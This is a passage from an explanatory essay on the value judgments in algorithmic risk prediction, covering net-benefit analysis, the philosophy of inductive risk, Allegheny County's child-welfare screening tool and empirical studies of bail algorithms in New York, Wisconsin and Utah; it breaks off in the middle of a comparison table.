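Researchers then plot the system's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody. The system is worth using only at thresholds where its net benefit is higher than both.

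In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg imagine a study of 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Of the 100, 25 have a high-grade tumour that needs treatment. Doctors currently biopsy all 100 men, which finds the 25 tumours but puts the other 75 men through a needless and unpleasant procedure. If doctors used a new marker to choose whom to biopsy, they would biopsy only 72 men and find 22 of the tumours, with 50 needless biopsies. The marker classifies 47 men correctly, compared with 25 under current practice.

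To find the loss ratio, the researchers ask a urologist how many biopsies are worth doing to find one high-grade cancer. If the answer is ten, the urologist would accept nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, so *r* is 1/9. Per 100 men, the net benefit is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for using the marker. At this ratio, the marker is slightly worse for patients even though it is nearly twice as accurate. A man who would want a biopsy only if his risk were at least 20% has a loss ratio of 1/4. For him, the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3. The two options have equal net benefit at a risk threshold of about 11%, and the marker is better above it.

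The same imaginary study includes a statistical model that beats both the marker and biopsy for all at every risk threshold from 5% to 20%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing one above 20%. Doctors and patients could therefore agree to use the model while disagreeing about the loss ratio, although each would still need a threshold.

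This helps the argument from accuracy considerably, because a system has to do better only at the weightings that reasonable people hold. Agreeing on a range of weightings is still a value judgment, but it is much easier than agreeing on one number. It is probably harder for bail than for biopsies, because people disagree far more about how bad a needless detention is. The choice of ratio can matter for bail too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Wisconsin trial and found that a judge alone was clearly preferable to the risk tool alone only at loss ratios of about 1.8 or more.

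A better prediction model does not always improve decisions. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models for prostate biopsy. One had an AUC of 0.67 and the other 0.61, so the first was better by the usual standard. But neither beat biopsying every man with a raised blood test unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%. Few men would want to wait for a risk that high, so for most patients even the better model would not have improved on deciding without a model.

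### Does acting on the risk help?

The calculations so far have assumed that intervening prevents the bad outcome. Sometimes that assumption is safe. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry, so a rain forecast is enough to make the decision.

Medicines protect people less reliably than umbrellas do. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a stroke or another serious side effect. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A risk score still helps the doctor decide whom to treat, since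 people at higher risk gain more from the drug. But the doctor can't set the threshold without knowing how well the drug works, and even perfect predictions of heart attacks would not reveal that.

The gap is wider when an action helps some high-risk people and does nothing for others. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) study this with a simple mathematical model in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*. The following numbers illustrate it. A college has 1,600 students, and each needs enough money and enough calculus to stay. A quarter of them lack money and a quarter lack calculus, independently. So 300 lack only money, 300 lack only calculus and 100 lack both, and all 700 will drop out. The college can give a student financial aid or tutoring, but not both. Each costs half as much as keeping a student is worth.

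| What the college knows about each student | Accuracy in predicting dropout | Students it would tutor | Students kept | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will drop out | 100% | 700 | 300 | −50 |
| Whether the student lacks calculus | 81% | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Whether the student lacks calculus and nothing else | 75% | 300 | 300 | 150 |

The perfect prediction identifies the 700 students who will leave, but not why they will leave. Tutoring all of them costs more than it achieves, as does giving them all financial aid, so the college would be better off doing nothing. A calculus test predicts dropout less accurately but is a much better guide to whom to tutor. The most useful fact in the table identifies exactly the students whom tutoring would keep, even though it is the worst predictor of dropout.

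Predicting dropout does become worthwhile if help is cheap. If tutoring and aid cost a tenth as much as keeping a student is worth, the perfect prediction yields a net gain equal to keeping 230 students. Knowing either of the other two facts would yield a gain equal to keeping 440, because the college could tutor the students it picks out and give aid to the rest.

Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for yes-or-no outcomes, predicting the outcome is the best possible guide to action only if the same action would solve the problem for everybody. They think this is unlikely in practice. Their proof assumes that the decision-maker knows exactly how each problem leads to the outcome and can measure anything. A real college might have only midterm grades, in which case a dropout score could still be the best guide available. Even so, the theorem suggests that a college may gain more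 from finding out why students leave than from predicting more accurately which ones will.

Real programmes have had mixed results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation by seven percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. A non-randomized study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested little or no effect. The contrast fits the theory, because Georgia State looks for specific problems that its advisers can act on. But the programmes also differ in their students' ages and in how much help they provide, so the comparison is only suggestive.

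In bail decisions, detention resembles the umbrella in one respect, because a defendant in jail cannot flee. The effects of milder measures are less certain. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from Utah, allows for the possibility that cash bail prevents rearrest for some defendants and causes it for others.

One possible solution is to predict the effect of an action instead of the risk. This is harder because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so researchers have to estimate the difference from groups, ideally in a randomized trial. Ranking people by effect can also change who comes first. Suppose one homeless person has a 90% risk of being homeless again in two years, which supported housing would reduce to 80%. Another has a 50% risk, which the same housing would reduce to 20%. The second person would come first in a ranking by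 effect, despite having the lower risk.

Many American homelessness services rank people by risk. Raji and colleagues note that this reflects a commitment to protecting the worst-off, whereas ranking people by how much they would benefit from help achieves the most improvement on average when housing is scarce. They want organisations to discuss that choice openly instead of making it by default when they adopt an existing tool. They add that if the available help does little for the people at greatest risk, the service may need to offer a different kind of help, which no ranking can provide.

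## Can the prediction itself be free of value judgments?

A decision about risk needs both a probability and a loss ratio. This suggests that a model could supply the probabilities and people could supply the values. If that works, a court or hospital could leave all the predicting to a machine without handing over any moral choices. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about a similar arrangement in which scientists supplied the probabilities.

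### Rudner and Jeffrey

Many philosophers of the time accepted that values affect which problems scientists study. But as Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they wanted to reserve the justification of theories "for reason and evidence alone".

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

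Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Accepting a hypothesis amounts to applying a threshold, and setting that threshold requires a loss ratio, which is how bad one kind of error is compared with the other.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, took this to show instead that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a test of whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. If the test makes this 99% likely, a vet might reasonably give the vaccine to pet monkeys while a doctor refuses to give it to children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them gets the wrong advice. Reporting the 99% probability lets each apply a suitable threshold.

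Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and must again have judged the evidence strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his own view, and he admitted that the view didn't look much like the way science is actually done. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving the probability that they are true.

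Rudner's objection is weaker than it looks, because someone can be 99% confident without also deciding to accept that they are. But publishing the number is a decision. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's original argument, but defends its conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Johnson explains in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that Douglas had also extended the argument. Douglas's point is that scientists speak with authority, so they have to consider what will happen if other people act on a mistaken statement.

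### From scientists to algorithms

Jeffrey's proposal seems to suit a model better than a scientist, since a model can produce a probability for every case without accepting any hypothesis. Johnson grants that computers may come closer than people to the ideal of a reasoner who only updates probabilities. However, most systems go on to classify people or things. For a program that detects human shapes, 75% accuracy can be enough if it switches on office lights, but it should be nearly perfect if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians.

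Developers make other value judgments earlier, while building the model. In *On Predicting Recidivism* (published online in 2020), the philosopher Justin Biddle looked for them in tools that predict reoffending. According to Grote and Buchholz's summary in *Shaking up the dogma*, he found them in defining the problem, choosing the data, balancing accuracy against ease of interpretation, defining fairness, presenting the output, and deciding how much to disclose. Grote and Buchholz think people can settle some of these trade-offs without appealing to moral values. For example, if an easily understood model predicts as well as an opaque one, nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

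Johnson makes a more general argument from *underdetermination*, the fact that any set of data is compatible with many different conclusions. Every learning method therefore needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple theories. Johnson denies that we can cleanly separate assumptions that help us find the truth from those that serve social ends. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between men and women. Treating everybody alike was the simple assumption, but in practice it made men the standard. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous.

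Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, replies that this conclusion is hasty, since developers often choose an assumption because they believe it is true of their subject. His example is a 1989 neural network that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers assumed that a visual feature worth detecting in one part of an image was probably worth detecting elsewhere too, a belief about images that has nothing to do with politics. Sterkenburg adds that if the assumptions behind all learning have no ultimate justification, moral values can't provide one either.

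Sterkenburg still concludes that values enter into the prediction. The designers of the digit reader trained it on postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, and had to judge that this handwriting was representative enough. They also chose a measure of error partly because it suited their training method. The evidence didn't determine either choice. Sterkenburg leaves open whether mere convenience counts as a value in Johnson's sense, and he concedes that it may be impossible to separate the learning step from the choices around it.

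Sterkenburg seems right that wanting accuracy is not a disguised political aim. But his argument applies to only part of the process, and the Ambien example is more about how researchers designed a trial than about how anyone learns from data. To find out whether the division of labour works, we have to look at what developers decide when they build a particular tool.

### Five choices behind one score

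Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline workers decide whether to investigate a family after someone reports that a child may be in danger. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), workers can see what the caller said and hundreds of items from public records. The tool condenses the records into a single risk score, and guidelines strongly encourage workers to investigate the families with the highest scores. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an ACLU audit by Gerchick and colleagues, notes that the county must investigate any allegation of abuse or severe neglect. The score therefore matters for the less serious allegations, where workers have a choice.

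The county wants to know which children are at risk of maltreatment, but much maltreatment happens out of sight, so the developers needed a different target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe that target as placement in foster care or several referrals to the agency within two years. Associated Press reporting published by the Pulitzer Center mentions only foster care. Referrals show whom neighbours and teachers suspect, while placements show how the agency and the courts responded. If the target is placement, flagging a child whom officials later remove without good reason counts as a correct prediction of danger, and a child whose abuse nobody discovers counts as safe. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, notes that "accuracy" always means accuracy about the chosen output. A model that predicts placement more accurately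 could therefore predict maltreatment less accurately.

The developers also had to choose the data. Because the tool draws on public services, it has little information about families who pay for therapy through private insurance, as Wang and colleagues note. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the ACLU, says the audit criticised the county for collecting too much data and having no way to amend old records. The tool uses behavioural health records, which often reveal a disability.

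A family's predicted risk depends on which data the model uses, and no single probability is the correct one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 families have a record of publicly funded mental health treatment. Of these 100, 20 will have a child placed in foster care, compared with 45 of the other 900. A model that uses the treatment records gives the first group a risk of 20% and the second 5%. A model without them gives everyone 6.5%. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the county investigates families with a risk above 10%, it would investigate every family in the treatment group under the first model and nobody under the second.

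Both models' probabilities are correct, but the first model is more informative, which is an advantage. It also makes investigation more likely for parents who sought treatment, which might lead some parents to avoid treatment. Whether the extra information is worth that harm is a value judgment.

When developers check a tool for unequal treatment, they choose which groups to compare, and that choice limits which differences they can find. Researchers have mostly compared Allegheny's families by race, with results that appear to conflict. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate. Two of the three had helped to develop it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues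 in which the tool's own decisions were racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Both findings can be true if workers with the tool treat families more equally than either workers without it or the tool on its own would. Neither comparison could show how the tool treats parents with disabilities, and the ACLU found that it marked them as risky.

Developers train a model to minimize its total penalty for errors, and they choose how to calculate that penalty using a *loss function*. A different penalty can make a different prediction best, which follows from Recht's idea of metrical determinism. Suppose a group of families look identical in the data, and 30% of them have the outcome. The table shows what a model should report for these families under different penalties.

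| Penalty for an error | Best number to report |
|---|---|
| The Brier score | 30% |
| The size of the gap between forecast and result | 0% |
| The Brier score, with missed cases counting nine times as much | 79% |

The last penalty builds a loss ratio of 1/9 into the number. If a county treats the 79% as an ordinary probability and applies the usual 10% threshold for that ratio, it counts the harm of a missed case twice. It will investigate families whose true risk is as low as about 1.2%. The correct threshold for these inflated numbers is 50%.

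Developers can avoid this problem by training with the Brier score or another penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model reports the true probabilities. This keeps prediction fairly separate from value judgments. The separation is less complete when a model is too simple to match the actual rate in every group, because the choice of penalty then affects which groups' rates the model gets wrong.

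Finally, developers decide how to report the result. Suppose a family has three children whose risks are 10%, 10% and 40%. The family's score could be the highest risk (40%), the average risk (20%), or the chance that at least one child has the outcome (51% if the risks are independent). The first and third tend to be larger in bigger families, while an average can hide one child's high risk. Sorting scores into bands hides other differences. If one band covers risks from 10% to 20%, a worker with a threshold of 15% can't tell which families in it to investigate.

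*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that the county held six community meetings about the tool, where presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. The outside groups named in an official evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not parents whom the agency had investigated. Those parents had an obvious interest in the design choices because, as the ACLU of Florida puts it, a tool's design can make the same people seem more or less in need of investigation.

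### Against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think problems like Allegheny's are typical. Their term *predictive optimization* covers systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They say this approach is appealing because it "seems to remove politics from policymaking". A developer can look for the rule that best predicts an outcome instead of arguing, as a legislature must, about who deserves help.

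"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages, identifies 47 possible examples, and studies eight closely, including the Allegheny tool. It raises seven objections and reports at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases. One is that a good prediction may not show which action would help. Another is that the predicted outcome may differ from what people care about, as when a health company used the cost of patients' care to stand for their medical needs.

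Models can also fail when used in a new place. The PSA's developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. A threshold that suited the original data would jail far too many people there. Wang and colleagues argue that social outcomes are hard to predict even without a change of place, because the data omit much of what affects people's lives and some crimes are impulsive.

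They add that no technical fix can remove every difference in how a system's errors affect different groups. People also need a way to challenge decisions, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the staff time that automation was supposed to save. In 2013, the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents and eventually to the government's resignation. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data that the parents could not correct.

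Their last objection is that people change their behaviour in response to a system. They imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Where an applicant lives turns out to predict risk well, so families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to get their children a licence. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks.

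Because these problems are so common, Wang and colleagues want to require developers to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. They say that civil society currently has to show that a system is harmful.

A defender can reply that people's decisions have many of the same defects. A hotline worker without a score can't observe maltreatment either, and must rely on much the same records. Johnson notes that the conflict between standards of fairness arises for human judges too. A parent may find a worker's hunch even harder to challenge than a score. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and say it doesn't require anyone to state their aims. Oregon withdrew a similar child-welfare tool after criticism of Allegheny's, but that helps families only if workers decide better without it.

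This reply is strong against anyone who rejects a tool just because it has flaws. But unaided judgment isn't the only alternative. Many places use an age limit and a driving test to decide who may drive, rather than a risk model or an official's hunch. Teenagers know the rule years in advance and can plan around it. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that simple formulas worked out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. Written rules can be crude, though, interest groups can bend them, and officials rarely test whether they work. A developer should therefore have to show that a model improves on the best realistic alternative, whether a person or a rule, and the model's critics should make the same comparison.

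A badly chosen target also affects more families than one worker's odd idea of danger, because the tool applies it to every family it scores. But the county can find the target in a document and change it for everyone at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of a whole staff.

### What a threshold can't fix

Jeffrey's division of labour does work for the loss ratio. If a model gives calibrated probabilities of a clearly described event, people with different thresholds can all use them, just as his doctor and vet can. Whether a fifth of the families with a 20% score have a child placed in foster care doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of foster care.

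The people who set the threshold can also undo some of the developers' choices. If they know that missed cases counted nine times as much as false alarms in training, they can convert a predicted risk of 79% back to 30%. But no threshold can turn a risk of placement into a risk of maltreatment, or recover three children's separate risks from one score for the family. Anyone who is meant to supply the values therefore has to take part before training, while the target, the data and the form of the report can still be changed.

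Developers can leave more of the weighing to decision-makers by predicting several outcomes separately. The PSA does this, so a judge who cares much more about violence than about missed hearings can weigh the predictions accordingly. With a single combined score, the developers would already have decided how much each outcome counts.

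## Would an algorithm make better bail decisions than judges?

Bail is a good test of the argument from accuracy because courts decide many similar cases and record what released defendants do next. In a simulation of New York City bail decisions, an algorithm cut missed hearings by about a quarter while jailing the same number of people. In a randomized trial in Wisconsin, the PSA, the points system from Hassan Travis's case, did not improve a judge's decisions. These results can both be right because the studies tested different tools in different ways. Neither study settles how much risk justifies jail.

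### Outcomes that nobody sees

Kleinberg and colleagues studied judges' decisions on whether to release 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a hearing. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing, so the algorithm was designed to predict that risk. The researchers call this outcome "crime" for convenience, which makes their results easy to misread.

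The algorithm consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It used the defendant's age, charge and criminal record (including earlier missed hearings), but not race. The researchers trained it on data from released defendants and tested it on 110,938 cases that were not in the training data.

The training data had a serious gap because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where outcomes are visible only for people who received one of the decisions. In a hypothetical example from the study, judges can see gang tattoos but the algorithm can't. The tattoos are a strong sign of risk, and judges never release a young defendant who has one. The records would then show only how young defendants without tattoos behave. An algorithm trained on those records would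 underestimate the risk of the young people in jail and might recommend releasing them.

Kleinberg and colleagues add that the classic comparisons of formulas with human experts largely ignored this problem, so it is hard to know how robust the results of those comparisons are. Burgess, for example, could score only the men Illinois had paroled.

If the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, researchers can check the records to see whether that person missed a hearing. They have to guess only when the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed.

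The records show that judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk. Of those released, 56% missed a hearing and 63% were arrested again before their case ended.

That could mean that judges misjudged the risk, or that they recognised it and accepted it because they thought jail was worse. In the second case, the judges would have made no mistake in prediction, and an algorithm that jailed these people would be imposing a different loss ratio.

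### Lenient and strict judges

To tell the two explanations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with one another. Because the staffing schedule largely determines who hears a case, lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, 6.6 percentage points more than the next group.

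If the stricter and more lenient judges agreed about who was risky and differed only in their thresholds for jailing people, the stricter judges would jail everyone the lenient judges jailed, plus the riskiest of the rest. All the extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them did. The others came from people with lower predicted risk.

The second group's extra detentions reduced missed hearings by 9.9% compared with the most lenient group, but jailing the same number of extra people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. The court could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction by jailing an additional 2.8% of defendants instead of 6.6%. This comparison doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because it only adds detentions to those the lenient judges had already ordered.

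The comparison would be unfair to the stricter judges if the lenient ones were unusually good at spotting hidden risks, because the algorithm would get credit for their skill. To check this, the researchers trained a second model only on people whom the lenient judges had released. If those judges had been better at spotting risk, the model would have underestimated how often other judges' defendants missed court, but its predictions were about right.

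This is strong evidence against the idea that judges merely tolerate more risk than the algorithm does. Risk tolerance can explain how many people a judge jails, but not why a stricter judge would release a high-risk defendant and jail a low-risk one.

### What the algorithm could gain

The study's best-known figures come from a bigger simulation, in which the algorithm ranks every defendant by risk and the court jails the riskiest. This requires releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers filled in their outcomes using those of similar defendants whom judges had released. The table shows the results converted to numbers per 1,000 defendants. Its last two rows show the worst case, in which every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed a hearing if released.

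| | Jailed | Released and missed a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, same number of missed hearings | 154 | 113 |
| Worst case, same number jailed | 264 | 97 |
| Worst case, same number of missed hearings | 215 | 113 |

The main estimates are therefore about 25% fewer missed hearings, or about 42% fewer people in jail. Even in the worst case, the reductions are about 14% and 19%. The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases.

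A similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties predicted whether they would miss a hearing or be arrested again. It found that an algorithm could reduce missed hearings and new arrests by 19% while releasing the same number of defendants, or jail 24% fewer people without increasing either outcome. Sophisticated machine learning explains only part of such gains. In New York, logistic regression, a much older statistical method, also beat the judges, though the newer algorithm's gain was 25% larger than that of logistic regression.

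Either option would improve on the judges' decisions whatever the loss ratio. But a court that adopted the algorithm would have to choose one of them or something in between, and the predictions don't determine which it should choose.

The figures also assume that courts follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues expect a real algorithm only to advise judges, who could override it, so the figures indicate how large the gains could be. The real effects might be smaller if judges overrode the algorithm badly, or larger if they overrode it well, and it would take an experiment to find out which.

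### Goals the model leaves out

An algorithm can appear to beat judges because it is designed for one goal, while judges have several. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted payoff bias*. For example, suppose a judge releases a risky defendant to protect a potential victim from retaliation by the defendant's friends. If researchers counted only missed hearings, the release would look like a mistake.

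The researchers considered whether judges might have been trying to prevent violence, although New York law didn't require them to. But jailing the same number of people, chosen by their predicted risk of missing court, would also have reduced new arrests by 11% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes would have reduced arrests for them by 57%, and would still have done better than the judges on missed hearings. The researchers could also keep the racial make-up of the jail population the same with almost no loss of accuracy.

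Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they could not test whether judges were taking these into account. A judge might, for example, release a single mother to keep her children out of foster care. As indirect evidence, the researchers cite a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is fairly weak because judges might also follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

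Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law gives judges an unusually narrow goal. They say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also consider retribution, remorse and deterring others. An algorithm might predict reoffending better than a judge and still choose worse sentences. Their case for the algorithm is therefore strongest where the law has already settled much of how to weigh values.

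### How judges go wrong

Judges in New York treated high-risk defendants least consistently, although one might expect judges who predict badly to err mainly on borderline cases. They released nearly all low-risk defendants, but some high-risk defendants were very likely to go to jail while others with the same predicted risk were likely to go home.

To find out why, the researchers trained another model to predict what the judges would do, without giving it any information about missed hearings. This "predicted judge" applied the judges' usual habits to the facts in the file and ignored everything else, such as a defendant's manner in court. It did better than the real judges. If the second most lenient group of judges had followed it, they could have achieved the same reduction in missed hearings with 29% fewer extra detentions. Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study of clinicians found the same pattern.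 Whatever else the judges were responding to, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average.

Other research suggests that judges have fairly simple habits. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a study of bail decisions in the United Kingdom in which a few cues, considered in a fixed order, were enough to model what judges did. Judges may therefore already be using something like a formula, but applying it somewhat inconsistently.

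In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan sets out the conditions under which researchers can use past decisions to detect mistakes that a judge's values cannot explain, and develops a statistical test for them. Suppose a judge jails people with one kind of record and releases people with another, although the second group is much more likely to miss court. If the judge has no reason to value the liberty of the two groups differently, no single risk threshold is consistent with both choices.

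Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' risk. The true share could be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still predict poorly. But this is a much weaker claim than that the algorithm beats every judge, partly because the test allows for a wide range of values that judges might hold.

According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, Rambachan found that replacing judges' decisions with a model's would be an improvement where judges make systematic mistakes. The effect of replacing all their decisions depends on the policy preferences one assumes. This supports delegating some bail decisions, but not handing over all of them before settling what the system should aim for.

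### The trial in Wisconsin

A simulation can't show how a judge will respond to a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases people without a deposit. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. Their results cover 1,891 first arrests and use interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

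Randomization avoids the problem of selective labels. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without the score, and 600 of these people get signature bonds and stay out of trouble. In another 1,000 cases, the judge sees the score, and 620 do. Because the cases are assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 20 more of them when shown the score, and so must have imposed cash bail needlessly on about 20 fewer. The researchers can measure this change without knowing which people on cash bail would have stayed out of trouble.

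In the real trial, the score made little difference. Without it, the judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, but the researchers found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions, false positives or false negatives. The best rule they found for when to show the judge the score, which limited it to people with high scores and a warning flag for violence, would have prevented only about one wrong decision per 100 cases.

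Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. This is harder to answer because the PSA never decided a case alone in the trial. When the judge imposed cash bail on someone whom the PSA would have released, nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released. The method therefore gives a range of possible results. Across that whole range, the PSA would have produced more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

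The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose bail or release. It too was harsher than the judge and produced more false positives. This result provides little evidence about current AI systems, because Llama 3 is old by 2026 standards and received only the few facts that the PSA uses, without the police report or anything said in court.

The judge alone was clearly better than the PSA alone once the loss ratio reached 1.78, which means counting a needless demand for cash bail as nearly twice as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested. Many people would put the ratio lower, and at lower ratios the trial did not show which was better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

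### The same scores in Utah

The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own Decision Making Framework to turn those scores into recommendations that suit local circumstances and values. A defendant who scored 4 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest would have the same predicted risk in any county. A county with plenty of supervision officers might recommend release with regular check-ins, while a county with none might recommend cash bail.

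This matters for the Wisconsin trial, because "the PSA alone" there means the PSA's scores plus Dane County's framework. The extra false positives could come from poor predictions, or from a framework that recommends bail at too low a risk. If the framework is the cause, the county could fix the problem by revising the framework without changing the scores.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows how much the local setting matters. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges made their first decision about release without a hearing, after reading the charges, the arresting officer's one- or two-paragraph account, any criminal record they looked up, and, in a random half of cases, the PSA's report.

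In Wisconsin, the PSA was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, but in Utah the judges were much harsher than the PSA. There, the PSA recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges granted release without bail in 18% of cases when they did not see the recommendation and in 24% when they did.

The rearrest figures alone can't show whether the judges or the PSA made better decisions. When judges without the PSA's report imposed bail on people the tool would have released, 14% of those people were arrested again within two years. That rate doesn't establish that they should have been released, because bail may have kept some of them in jail for part of that time or changed how they behaved. Nobody knows how many would have been arrested again without it.

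### Triage scores

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to argue for a different kind of prediction. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail. What the *triage score* adds is an estimate of what would happen if the judge imposed bail. It gives the chances that a defendant belongs to each of four groups:

| Group | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
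|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest if released without bail, so their risk scores would be the same. Cash bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% but wouldn't change the second's. If a rearrest counts as a harm of 1 and imposing bail as a harm of 0.2, bail is better for the first defendant, because its expected harm is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 for release. Release is better for the second, because bail would raise the expected harm from 0.4 to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

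The method also allows for regret. Someone might think it worse to impose bail on a defendant who would not have been rearrested without it than on one whose rearrest it prevented, even though neither is rearrested, because bail achieved nothing in the first case.

Researchers can't sort individuals into the four groups, but with two further assumptions they can estimate how well a whole system of decisions performs. The first is that the value of the actual outcome and the value of the outcome the other decision would have produced simply add together. The second is that the researchers have all the information that influenced the judges. This is doubtful in most courts, where a judge sees the defendant and listens to lawyers, but plausible in Utah because the judges worked from files that the researchers also obtained.

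The results depended on the values the researchers chose. As they gave more weight to the downsides of cash bail, decisions made with the PSA's advice were better than unaided decisions in a wider range of cases, which makes sense because the advice was more lenient than the judges. Changing the amount of regret, or the harm of a crime committed while on bail, could also change which decisions were better. Imai and colleagues say that decision-makers should choose values that reflect their own ethical views, and don't recommend any particular set.

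The two trials show that whether the PSA improves bail decisions depends on where it is used. Someone who cares most about avoiding needless bail would prefer the judge to the tool in Dane County, but would want judges in Utah to have the tool's advice. The PSA calculates its scores the same way in both places, so the difference must come from the local frameworks, the judges and the defendants.

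### Why the studies disagree

The New York study and the Wisconsin trial seem to give opposite answers, but they differ in almost every respect.

| | New York City | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four Utah counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Machine-learning model trained on the city's own cases | PSA and local framework | PSA and local framework |
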